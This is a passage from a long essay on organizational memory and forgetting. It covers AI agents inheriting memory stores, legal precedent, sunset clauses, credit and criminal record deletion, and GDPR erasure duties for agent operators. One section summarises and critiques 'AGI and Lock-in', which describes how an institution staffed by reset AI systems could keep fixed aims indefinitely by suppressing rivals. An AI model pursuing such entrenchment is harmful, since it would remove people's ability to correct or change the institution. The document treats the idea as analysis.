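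The stronger models did better with summaries, but still worse than when they handled the whole series themselves. Inherited mistakes can't fully explain this pattern, which persisted when Choi and colleagues compared only runs with the same earlier successes and failures. They tested only open models, which read their full histories instead of retrieving a few records, and they measured working habits rather than beliefs. Still, a model that gives up its own good habits after reading the files is a poor substitute for March's recruits.

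Summaries can also leave out facts that a model later needs. Goyal and Ray tested this with two small models and 48 invented histories, having each model answer questions from its own notes and from the other's. With the other's notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points and the other's fell by 13.3. Most of the accuracy lost with notes came from facts that the note-writing model had left out. Facts in a fixed format, such as project, deadline and date, survived the switch between models almost perfectly, but such a format holds only the kinds of facts that its designer planned for.

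Goyal and Ray also had the new model repair the inherited notes. They counted a repair as successful if the model reached at least 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. It never succeeded using the old notes alone, but succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction when it had the original history.

The new model therefore picks up the old one's habits from full histories, and if it gets only notes, it misses whatever the old one left out. An operator who wants the new model to judge for itself should probably keep the full histories but not show them to it for every task. Deleting the histories and keeping the notes would be the worst choice, because the new model could read its predecessor's conclusions but not the evidence for them.

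An inherited memory need not limit an agent that can revise it. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), an agent that took over the memory of a different user's agent and could keep updating it did about as well as an agent that built its own from nothing. But that experiment measured ordinary performance, not whether the agent would abandon a false belief.

A new model would probably not approach the question of the valve supplier as a newcomer would. It might ask sooner why the note exists, but the memory store would not contain the reason.

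### Replacing the agents and keeping the rules

In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced a team's members but kept the rules those members had made. RELIC is a system for teams of agents that write software together. When a problem recurs, members propose a rule, which the system enforces once the team approves it. In one run, changes to shared code kept breaking other members' work. An agent proposed a review rule at step 12, and the team adopted it at step 21 and amended it at steps 33 and 59. By the end of the run, the system had enforced it 211 times.

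To test how much such rules help newcomers, Du and colleagues assigned new products to agents with empty memories, all running on GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents' software passed 25.4% of tests when they inherited no rules, 34.6% when they received old rules as text, and 41.2% when the system also enforced them. The benefit of enforcement over text alone is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 15.6 points.

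This is good evidence for keeping organizational memory when members change. We can learn little from it about changing course, because Du and colleagues did not let agents propose or revise rules in this test. The newcomers had to work under their predecessors' rules even if they could have found better ones.

Teams in the main study could revise and retire rules, but of the 405 rules they adopted over 60 runs, 393 were still in force at the end. Each run had only 336 steps and a fixed set of requirements, which gave rules little chance to become outdated. Over several years, a rulebook that gains more than thirty rules for each one it loses could become a serious obstacle to changing course. Du and colleagues leave expiry dates for rules, and deliberate forgetting in general, to future work.

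### One firm, nine eras and four memories

In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) simulated a technology firm from 1990 to 2040. A language model plays all sixteen roles in the firm. At the start of each of nine eras, the firm must decide what business to be in. Three departments write memos based on a briefing that contains only facts from before the era began. A critic called the Red Team attacks the proposals, and the chief executive chooses. A judge then scores the choice, using real history for the first six eras, and adds lessons to the Playbook, the firm's memory store. From the second era on, every memo must cite or argue against one of these lessons.

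Ghosh ran the simulation four times and counted how often the firm took on a new identity.

| Run | Model | Lessons in the Playbook | Changes of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5.5 | About 40, mostly on technology and market structure | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | Luna 6 | 9, on market structure and buyers | 8 of 8 |
| 3 | Luna 6 | 9, on buyers, regulated work and evidence | 8 of 8 |
| 4 | Luna 6 | 15, all on how to validate an idea | 3 of 8 |

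The fourth firm ran small manual trials for fifty years and never built a product. It also received the highest average score for the historical eras, because the scoring rewarded caution. Ghosh concludes that what a firm remembered determined its character.

The experiment is too weak to establish that. The fourth run was also the only one in which the Red Team had its own continuous context. The Red Team set numerical conditions for stopping every project, for example if fewer than three of ten support managers confirmed a problem, and this could have caused both the endless trials and the lessons about trials. The trials could also have led to the lessons rather than the reverse, because the judge wrote each lesson after seeing what the firm had done.

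The other three runs are also not independent of one another. In the second run, the model reused company names from the first, whose records it had probably read. In every run, the same model acted as both the firm and the judge, and it already had information about which technologies had succeeded. Ghosh, an independent researcher working alone, acknowledges most of these problems and proposes a controlled version with five to ten runs per condition, some without a Red Team or a Playbook, and a judge from a different model family.

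In all 24 of Ghosh's eras with a historical answer, the judge rated the firm's understanding of the coming technology higher than its choice of business, by an average of 1.9 points out of 10. In the first run, a 1990 memo identified hypertext, the idea behind the web, but the board chose to build an email gateway. In 1996 a memo proposed ranking search results by clicks. The board built a document exchange for businesses instead, and dropped the search idea two years later.

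### Orders, careers and deliberate disagreement

Ghosh's firms had instructions to reinvent themselves in every era unless they could justify staying the same. Three of them changed identity every time, but the first firm usually moved into a business close to its existing one. New instructions may therefore change what a company calls itself more easily than what it does. But the instructions also required a first product that fewer than twenty people could build, which may explain some of the modest choices.

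Rewriting instructions is still an advantage, because it reaches fifty agents at once. But somebody has to know what to write, and in March's model nobody knows that once everyone agrees. An instruction also competes with the agent's memory, and Xu and colleagues' agents improved only slightly when told that their software had changed.

The reply about careers also has some force. Hadfield and Koh note that designers can in principle choose an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. Designers could presumably also remove any reason to protect an old decision. But agents can get stuck without a selfish motive. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent assigned work in each of 50 rounds to one of two other agents, one of which was better at it. A standard statistical rule that balances trying both against using the better one ended up mostly choosing the better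 one. The language models had no jobs or reputations to protect, yet they typically chose one agent within a few rounds and stayed with it to the end, even when it was the worse of the two.

Deliberate disagreement is the most promising of the four replies because it supplies what, according to the argument, is missing. The manufacturer could run some agents on another developer's model, or have agents do some tasks without access to the store. Suppose the supplier sends 17 quotes a year, each the cheapest on offer, and each quote has a one-in-ten chance of going to an agent that can't see the old notes. The chance of at least one order within a year is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or about 83%. That order would provide the first new evidence about the valves since the quarrel.

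Rodan's results on experimenting members suggest that the exceptions have to cover settled questions. A Red Team is not enough because it can only block proposals, not supply new ones.

Deliberate disagreement also costs money, because an agent without notes will get some part numbers and customs codes wrong, and most of its departures from the routine will make things worse. A company with human staff gets newcomers whether or not it wants them, but in a company run by agents, somebody has to decide to pay for them. The need for newcomers is hardest to see when all the agents agree.

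### When an opinion returns as evidence

Agreement can also grow stronger without any new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models a group of people who consult the same AI. Each person makes noisy measurements of some quantity and tells the AI their current estimate. The AI combines the estimates and sends the result to everyone. People treat the combined estimate as independent information, although it includes their own earlier estimates, so they count those twice. Then they report their new estimates, and the cycle repeats.

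If N − 1 people use the AI, λ₁ is the weight it gives to each person, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to it, every full cycle multiplies the influence of an old opinion by

g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Everyone's estimate approaches the truth when g is at most 1, but the group becomes certain of a false value when g is greater than 1, because recycled opinions grow exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount each time. If g is 1.1, an early opinion has 117 times its original weight after 50 cycles. With 100 people, g exceeds 1 if both weights are just above 0.1.

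A shared memory store could take the AI's place in this cycle. If fifty agents read the note about the supplier and each then writes a report that the supplier is unreliable, the store holds 51 apparent warnings about a single quarrel. Recording the source of each warning would break the cycle, because a reader could trace them all back to the same 400 valves.

The model assumes that nobody makes such a check and that trust in the AI never falls. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and knowledge the AI gets from other sources, work against the effect. In their simulation, 100 language-model agents did converge on extreme opinions about four political and social topics, but the agents received no new evidence and had instructions on how far to trust the authority they consulted.

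Qiu and colleagues also looked for the effect in about 838,000 real chatbot conversations collected over a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could examine. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

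A more basic limitation of their data is that people can write about a narrower range of subjects without believing anything false or becoming less willing to change their minds. Other changes around the time of an update could also have affected what they wrote about. The conversations are at most an early sign of the feedback, and they are not evidence that it has made a false belief permanent.

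### Could an institution keep its aims forever?

An organization may correct its beliefs and still never reconsider its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue fixed aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They do not argue that this is likely. Their case has four steps:

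1. **Storage.** The institution records its aims in digital minds that can interpret them in new situations. Error correction and copies in many places protect the records from damage.
2. **Staff.** AI systems that share these aims replace human officials, who have goals of their own and may rebel.
3. **Drift.** Learning might gradually change an AI's values, so the institution often resets its systems to a tested state. For difficult decisions it starts up fresh copies of the original.
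4. **Rivals.** An institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically prevents anyone else from becoming strong enough to disrupt it.

The step about drift uses forgetting to prevent change. Unlike March's newcomers, a reset AI agrees with the founders completely, because it has lost whatever might have led it to question them. Wiping an agent's memory can free it from an old mistake, as with the valve supplier, but it can also restore a commitment the agent had learned to doubt.

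The end of death and retirement may matter less than it seems. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging, apparently because most dictators lose power in other ways. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

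The main objection is that an institution can't easily be both unchanging and competent. It has to keep learning to deal with a changing world, and Finnveden and colleagues concede that they can't rule out every way learning might alter its values. They suggest that it could, as a last resort, stop philosophical or even technological progress. An institution with rivals would fall behind if it did that, so the argument depends heavily on the institution being dominant. It also depends on solving the problem of how to give AI systems the intended goals, which remains unsolved. Finnveden and colleagues accept both conditions, and think a large majority of the world's powers could establish such an institution if they agreed to.

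No company is in that position. The manufacturer has competitors, owners and creditors, and any of them could force a change that its fifty agents would never propose.

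## Why do courts, legislatures and credit registers let the past lapse?

Britain's highest court also once needed outsiders to correct its mistakes. The House of Lords, whose senior judges then heard final appeals, held in *London Street Tramways v London County Council* (1898) that it had to follow its own earlier decisions. If one was wrong, only Parliament could change the law, as ICLR's *Can the Supreme Court depart from its previous decisions?* explains. Lord Reed, who became president of the UK Supreme Court in 2020, notes that the rule is older than the 1898 case. The House followed it until 1966.

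### What precedent is for

A legal precedent is a past decision that judges follow because an earlier court made it. Precedents let people plan. If judges have already settled what a clause in a lease means, a landlord and a tenant who disagree about it can look up the answer and stay out of court. Two tenants with the same lease also get the same answer from any judge, and nobody has to pay to argue the question again. Avoiding that expense mattered a great deal to Lord Halsbury, who gave the 1898 judgment. He accepted that the House of Lords would sometimes let an injustice stand, but thought it much worse to let lawyers reopen every settled question.

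The drawback of binding precedent is that a mistake by the highest court binds every court below. High Court judges in England must follow the Court of Appeal, which must follow the Supreme Court, as the UK Supreme Court set out in a 2016 judgment. Before 1966, anyone who challenged a bad House of Lords ruling could expect to lose in the lower courts and then again in the House itself. Few people pay for a lawsuit they expect to lose, so the ruling discouraged the cases that might have exposed it, much as the purchasing agent's note prevented the order that would have tested the valves.

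In 1929, for example, the House of Lords decided that people who occupy land owe trespassers no duty of care over dangers there. Judges who disliked the result sometimes avoided it by treating a trespassing child as a visitor whom the occupier had tacitly allowed in. The rule lasted until 1972, when the House heard the case of a six-year-old who had walked through a broken fence and been severely burned by a live railway line.

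By then the judges had given themselves the power to overrule it. In a Practice Statement in July 1966, they said they would still treat their past decisions as "normally binding" but would depart from one "when it appears right to do so". They recognized that following precedent too rigidly could cause injustice and hold back the law. A spokesman's example was a decision influenced by outdated conditions, according to *Legal Precedent Rule Relaxed*, a 1966 newspaper report in Papers Past.

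The House of Lords rarely used its power to overrule its own decisions. Lord Burrows, a Supreme Court judge, counts 14 cases in which it did so and at least one judge cited the Practice Statement, plus several in which none did. That is about one explicit use every three years until the Supreme Court replaced the House in 2009. Rose (2022), another judge of the court, contrasts the power's broad wording with its narrow application. Lord Reid, who sat in the House at the time, drew up guidelines under which the House would not use the power where people had legitimately relied on the old decision, and would use it only very rarely to reinterpret legislation.

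One reason for this caution is that a new ruling also applies to events that have already happened, so overruling can upset a contract that both sides signed relying on the old ruling. The Practice Statement mentions this danger, along with a special need for certainty in criminal law.

### Overruling or distinguishing?

A judge can also avoid following a precedent by distinguishing it, which means finding a relevant difference between the old case and the new one. The precedent remains law but covers fewer cases.

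*Overruling and the Instability of Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) uses a mathematical model to explain why appeal judges generally prefer distinguishing a precedent to overruling it. Judges in the model want the law to match their own preferences, but changing it takes effort. Only judges who strongly dislike a rule overrule it, and they replace it with the rule they like best. Later, a judge with the opposite bias does the same, so the law swings back and forth and rarely settles on the efficient rule.

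Suppose a judge who sympathizes with dog owners rules that an owner pays for a bite only if the dog has bitten someone before. A judge who sympathizes with victims could overrule this and make owners pay for every bite, and a third could restore the first rule, without any of the three making the law more precise.

If the second judge can only distinguish the earlier case, she might instead keep the old rule for victims who provoked the dog and make the owner pay for a first bite when the victim did nothing. The law then takes account of provocation, which it had ignored, and each judge's bias governs only some of the cases. In a companion article, *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that changes of this kind improve the law on average, even when every judge has an agenda.

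Evidence from real courts gives a reason to doubt that they reliably correct old mistakes if they have enough time. In *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer followed 465 decisions on the economic loss rule, which limits lawsuits over purely financial harm. American state appeal courts made these decisions in construction disputes from 1970 to 2005. The law did not settle in those 35 years, it developed differently from state to state, and the parties' relative economic power influenced it. The study covers only one rule in one industry.

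### Putting a date on claims and laws

Courts can reconsider a ruling only when somebody brings a suitable case, but legislatures can decide in advance when part of the past will no longer count.

A limitation period is a deadline for starting a lawsuit. In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 gives people six years to sue over most broken contracts. The deadline protects possible defendants, who would otherwise have to keep receipts for life and might have to answer an accusation after their witnesses had died. It also keeps judges from deciding cases on faded memories and encourages people to sue while the evidence is fresh.

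The law only stops the injured party from using the courts to act on the breach, and doesn't require anyone to forget it or destroy the contract.

A fixed deadline can be unfair to people who don't yet know they have a claim. In *Cartledge v Jopling* (1963), workers had developed lung disease from factory dust, and the damage had begun years before any doctor could have detected it. The House of Lords held that their time to sue had already expired. Parliament changed the law the same year, and today the three-year period for personal injury claims normally starts only when the injured person knows, or ought to know, the key facts. A similar exception applies to facts the defendant deliberately concealed.

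Sunset clauses put an end date on a law or a public agency. An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents find a majority to repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause lapses unless its supporters find a majority to renew it. The ten-year American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired this way in 2004, without its opponents having to pass a repeal. A sunset clause protects later voters from living under an emergency measure merely because nobody got around to repealing it.

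Critics usually object that legislators renew such laws routinely. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire in 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. The agencies that use a power have the most to say at its review, and few legislators want to be blamed for ending it just before an attack.

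Some laws deserve to be renewed, so renewal doesn't prove that a review was superficial. But a vote without a serious review may be worse than no vote, because it makes an old law look freshly approved. Sunset clauses probably work best where someone has to collect evidence about the law's effects before it expires.

### The case for a fresh start, and Posner's reply

Records about people raise a different problem, because the person harmed by an old record is rarely the one who benefits from reading it.

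When records were on paper, an employer who wanted to know about an old conviction might have had to search the files at a courthouse, and few bothered. Blanchette and Johnson, in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002), argue that this inconvenience let society forget, and so gave people a second chance, without anyone having to decide on it. Because computers made old records cheap to keep and easy to search, they want privacy policy to cover the disposal of data as well as its collection. They point out that American law already provided for a fresh start in bankruptcy, juvenile crime and credit reporting.

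Viktor Mayer-Schönberger's book *Delete* (2009) extends the argument to everyday life. People used to forget by default and remember with effort, and digital storage has reversed this. He fears that people will censor themselves if they know that anything they say may resurface, and he proposes that they set an expiration date on information when they save it. Blanchette's review compares the book with *Total Recall*, which came out at about the same time and celebrates the same change. European lawmakers have since given people a right to erasure.

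One of Mayer-Schönberger's examples is Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who lost her chance of a teaching certificate over a party photograph she had posted online. EPPC's *When Folly Is Forever*, a critical review, replies that her mistake was to publish something private and a little self-censorship might do people good. The photograph was also recent, so an expiration date might not have helped her.

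Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a judge, had made a more basic objection in 1978. He argued that people will go to some expense to conceal facts about themselves, and others to discover them, because those facts affect the terms of their dealings. Someone who hides a discreditable fact gets a job or a loan on better terms than the employer or lender would have offered had they known it. Posner calls such concealment "a species of fraud", in a passage quoted by Econlib (2005). He would not let the law help patients hide their medical histories from an insurer. He does not object to privacy where concealment harms nobody, and course notes from Pomona College give the example of what a person looks like in the shower.

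Arithmetic shows who might bear the cost. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow the same amount for a year. Ninety have clean records and a 2% chance of defaulting, and ten have past defaults and a 20% chance. A lender that loses the whole loan in a default, and ignores its other costs, breaks even at an interest rate of

r = p / (1 − p)

where p is the chance of default. If the lender can see the records, it charges the first group about 2% and the second group 25%. If the law hides them, the average chance of default is 3.8%, and everyone pays about 4%. The people with past defaults save a great deal, and those with clean records pay twice as much as before.

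Some people with clean records may then decide not to borrow. If half of them drop out, the average risk among the remaining 55 borrowers rises to 5.3%, and the rate has to rise to 5.6%, which may drive out more of them. Economists call this adverse selection. Because of it, hiding records can reduce total lending as well as shift its cost.

Posner assumes that lenders and employers give an old fact the weight it deserves. If they give it too much weight, hiding it could make their decisions more accurate. People might also accept slightly higher interest rates as insurance against a job loss or an illness ruining their credit for life.

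### What happens when a credit record disappears?

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to drop a personal bankruptcy from their reports after ten years. The removal works almost like an experiment because the statute sets its date, regardless of what happens in the person's life that year. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) used this rule to follow 44,353 Americans with past bankruptcies and 20,000 without one in Experian data.

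The former bankrupts with the best credit scores gained most. When the bankruptcy disappeared from their reports, those who had ranked between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the general population rose 19 percentile points. Their credit card limits rose by about $1,800. Removal did almost nothing for people with the lowest scores, whose reports contained many other negative entries.

The gains in credit score didn't last. In April 1996, people whose bankruptcies had dropped off their credit reports scored about 6 points higher than their 1994 scores predicted. Seventeen months later they scored about 8 points lower than predicted and had more debt and more missed payments. Musto concludes that the bankruptcies still contained useful information after ten years, and that some people had received more credit than they could handle. His data follow few people for more than two years after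 the removal, so he can't tell whether the trouble was permanent.

The law also applies only to the credit bureaus. Musto points out that a bank that lost money in a customer's bankruptcy can apparently keep its own record of the loss and refuse that customer forever.

Chile removed far more information at once. In February 2012 its Congress ordered credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of everyone who owed less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. This cleared the records of 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. The stated aim was to help people whom the 2010 earthquake had pushed into debt. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not on store cards or utility bills.

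In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model to predict each borrower's risk with and without the deleted records, to see how the deletion would have changed a lender's estimate. The predicted risk rose for 61% of borrowers, because the lender could no longer tell them from people who had defaulted.

They then compared these borrowers with others whose predicted risk had not changed. People whose predicted risk fell borrowed 11.7% more after the deletion, and those whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. The second group was larger, so total borrowing across the two fell by 3.5%, or about $40 million in six months. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to almost 35% within a year, while the rate on large loans didn't change. This is the pattern to expect from adverse selection.

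The borrowers who lost most were relatively poor and took small loans. Apart from having no defaults, they closely resembled the people the law helped. Seth Zimmerman, who co-wrote the study, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they are supposed to help.

The study measures only the credit market, so it leaves out any benefit to a family that could rent a home or find work more easily. Its interest rates are national medians, because the individual data contain no loan terms. The relief was often short even for the beneficiaries. The law didn't cover new defaults, and within three years the number of people with a reported default had nearly returned to its old level. Chile had passed a similar law in 2002, so borrowers who heard that the 2012 deletion would be the last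 had some reason to doubt it.

### What employers do without the record

Employers also guess who has a record when they can't see one. Many American states and cities have "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal history on the application form, though most can still check later. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after these laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name was typical of black or white men.

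Employers whose application forms had a box asking about criminal records were 63% more likely to call applicants without a record, so the box did keep out people with convictions. But at companies that had to remove it, the racial gap grew. For every 100 calls to black applicants, similar white applicants received 107 before the law and 143 afterwards. Agan and Starr think the best explanation is that employers used race to guess who had a conviction, and overestimated the real difference in conviction rates. The change hurt black men with no record, because they could no longer show that on the form.

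Removing the record might work better than removing the question about it. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, studied people in Michigan who had persuaded a court to clear a conviction. The state police keep a nonpublic copy, so this is closer to sealing than to erasure. Within a year, their wages were over 22% higher than their earlier wage trend predicted, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with very little work found more. They also had extremely low rates of later crime. But only 6.5% of those eligible cleared a conviction within five years.

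People who go through a court procedure may differ from those who don't. Some have probably recently decided to look for a better job, and their wages might have risen anyway. *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by studying records that disappear without any request. It links court files to federal tax data, which show whether a person had a job and what it paid. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) took a similar approach earlier in California, where a 2014 ballot measure turned some felonies into misdemeanors and officials processed the cases in a nearly random order.

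| Place | What changed | Average effect on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Courts cleared convictions on request | Wages up by over 22% in a year |
| Several states | Charges without a conviction left background checks after seven years | None found |
| Maryland | Convictions also left background checks after seven years, for lower-paid jobs | None found |
| Pennsylvania | The state automatically sealed charges without a conviction, some only 18 months old | None found |
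| California | Officials reduced felonies to misdemeanors | A gain only for people who had probably asked |

The lack of an effect doesn't seem to come from background-check companies ignoring the law. In one large company's data on more than 11 million charges, no charge without a conviction appeared after seven years. Nor is the reason that people didn't know their records had been cleared, because telling some of the Californians that their felonies had been reduced made no difference.

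Agan and colleagues suspect that the harm comes early. Someone with a new criminal charge loses a job or can't get one, and later employers still see the gap in their work history after the charge is cleared. The evidence from gig work fits this explanation. Ride-hailing platforms, for instance, check criminal records but hardly look at work history, and clearing a record led more people to take platform work, although the number doing so was very small at the start.

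Alternatively, many of these people might have earned little even without a record. *Understanding Criminal Record Penalties in the Labor Market*, a study from the US Census Bureau, attributes most of the earnings gap between workers with and without records to differences that predate the record. States should clear records sooner if early damage from a record is the main cause of low earnings. But if the prior differences are the main cause, clearing records at any time will do little for wages, though it may still help people find housing.

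### When does deletion help, and who pays?

Agan and colleagues point out that experiments with medical debt also suggest that timing matters. Paying off debts that were more than a year old improved neither people's finances nor their mental health. But when researchers cancelled bills before patients left the hospital, they later used more health care, and doctors detected more cases of diabetes and depression.

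However, deleting records early discards useful information, because a recent default or conviction usually predicts more about a person than an old one. By the time society can safely delete a record, it may already have done most of its harm to the person. Posner's objection is therefore strongest when a fresh start would help most. It is much weaker for dismissed charges, which may reveal little about the person, and for people like those in Michigan, whose later behavior gave employers little to fear.

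*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) estimates that removing old bankruptcies from American credit reports brought former bankrupts substantial benefits at a modest cost. The contrast with Chile may be due to the amount and age of the information deleted. American bankruptcies disappear one at a time after ten years, while Chile removed old and new defaults for a fifth of its adults at once.

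Even a limited deletion can harm people who had no record to delete. In 2017 American credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from their reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people whose records were removed became 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card after a year. Their card limits rose by 6%, but so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a public record, credit moved away from groups in which such records were common and towards groups in which they were rare.

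Deletion is therefore likely to hurt people with clean records whom a lender or employer can't tell apart from people with bad ones. They may never find out why. For example, a Chilean shopkeeper who had always paid on time would have noticed only that a small loan now cost more.

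## What must an agent's operator erase by law, and what must it keep?

Chile's Congress decided once, for everybody, which records had to be deleted. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, an operator has to decide this itself for each record it holds about a person. The GDPR usually wouldn't cover the purchasing agent's note about its supplier, because the supplier is a company and the law protects only human beings. But the emails the note is based on name the supplier's sales staff and the buyer who handled the dispute. Any of them could ask the manufacturer to delete what its agent holds about them, but other laws or a court may forbid it.

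### What the GDPR requires

The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. The manufacturer is the controller for the purchasing agent, even if another company hosts the memory store.

Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle, Article 5(1)(e), a controller may keep identifiable personal data only for as long as it needs the data for the purposes it is processing them for. The article sets no fixed period, and it applies even if nobody complains. This weakens much of the economic case for keeping everything, because a vague hope that a record will be useful one day does not count as a purpose under the GDPR.

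Article 17 lets a person demand erasure on any of six grounds, which the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, sets out in EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
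- The person successfully objects to the use, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller has used the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The controller can refuse to erase data it needs for one of five reasons, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*: free expression, a legal obligation or public task, public health, archiving and research in the public interest, and legal claims. Most companies that run agents will rely on legal obligations and legal claims. The exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU law or the law of a member state, so an American statute doesn't qualify.

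Under Article 12(3), the controller has one month to reply to a request. It can take up to two more if requests are complex or numerous, but must explain the delay within the first month. Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and the ICO, the British regulator, includes both the one-month deadline and the notice to recipients in its *Right to erasure* checklist. An agent that passes facts to a payroll service or another firm's agent therefore needs a record of what it sent and to whom.

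The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but the proposal was still in the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### Conversations, summaries, embeddings and lessons

A stored conversation with an employee is personal data. So is a summary such as "prefers early shifts because her father is ill", even without a name, if the agent files it under her staff number. An embedding filed under the same number is personal data too, and researchers have reconstructed short texts from their embeddings. An operator that deletes the conversation but keeps the summary or embedding has not fulfilled a request to erase her data.

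Lessons drawn from many people are harder to classify. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft adopted for public consultation in July, bases the classification on whether information relates to a person and whether somebody could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Identifying somebody means telling them apart from others, so that one could treat them differently, and doesn't require a name. On a street with many people in black suits and many people with dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits.

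Data are safely anonymous if, roughly, nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other information about them, or infer facts about them from it. The risk has to be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

Averages and totals can fail these tests. Suppose an agent notes in May that the 12 people in a department have taken 60 days of sick leave this year. One of them leaves, and the agent corrects the note to 41 days for the remaining 11. If the agent keeps both versions, anyone who can read them can easily work out that the person who left took 19 days. But a lesson such as "suppliers answer faster on Tuesdays", drawn from hundreds of emails, doesn't reveal who wrote any of them.

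The EDPB also wants operators to treat all of a mixed dataset as personal data unless they handle its parts separately. One lesson that points to an identifiable employee could therefore bring a whole file of otherwise anonymous lessons under the GDPR. Operators would be wise to store the two kinds separately and recheck the anonymous lessons from time to time, because new techniques and new data make people easier to identify. Even when a lesson is properly anonymous, storage limitation requires the operator to delete the conversations it came from if the agent needs only the lesson.

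### Do a model's weights contain personal data?

All of this concerns the memory store. If the manufacturer had trained its model on staff emails, an erasure request might also cover the model's weights, and European regulators have disagreed about that.

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model stores no personal data. Before training, software cuts text into fragments called tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training adjusts numbers that capture how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context. On this view, the model contains patterns of language but no record of Mia Müller. Researchers have extracted personal details from models, but the authority doubted that this changes the legal position, because such attacks require expertise, money and usually access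 to the training data, and some may be illegal.

If Hamburg was right, nobody can demand erasure from the model itself, but people would still have rights over what users type in, what the system puts out, and any database it consults. An agent's memory store is such a database, so the thesis never exempted it from these rights.

Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen, rejects the premise. Her *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten* (2025) points out that researchers have extracted training data from every relevant pretrained model, and that a user can sometimes do it by typing "Who is" and a name. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that another German regulator, in Baden-Württemberg, also accepted that numbers which encode data may allow someone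 to identify a person. *Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the small amount of personal data it has memorized, usually because that data appeared often in training, and that a prompt is needed to retrieve it.

The European board concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model qualifies only if it is very unlikely both that someone could extract those people's data from it and that ordinary queries would reveal the data. France's regulator interpreted the opinion to mean that the GDPR often applies to such models because they memorize personal data (CNIL, 2025).

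The Hamburg authority seems to have abandoned its thesis. Pesch, citing two independent sources, reports that it did so expressly at the hearing in a case before the Higher Regional Court in Cologne. In May 2025 that court refused to stop Meta from training its models on users' public posts.

Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were not an infringing copy of the pictures used in training, because the weights did not store the pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorized song lyrics and that this amounted to copying. Neither case was about privacy, but the Munich court's reasoning fits the board's approach better.

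The dispute matters little to a company that only gives an existing model a memory store, but it does matter to one that fine-tunes a model on its own files. Pesch recommends that such a company assess how easily someone could extract those files. She thinks removing data from a model is laborious but usually possible, and warns that it can make the remaining data easier to extract. Filtering the model's output may sometimes protect people well enough.

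### What have regulators told operators of agents?

On 20 July 2026 (the date Norton Rose Fulbright gives), France's data protection regulator (CNIL) and the government's advisory council on AI and digital affairs (CIANum) published a joint note, *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*. The note is exploratory and sets no rules. It confirms that the GDPR applies in full to agents and describes where agents make it difficult to follow.

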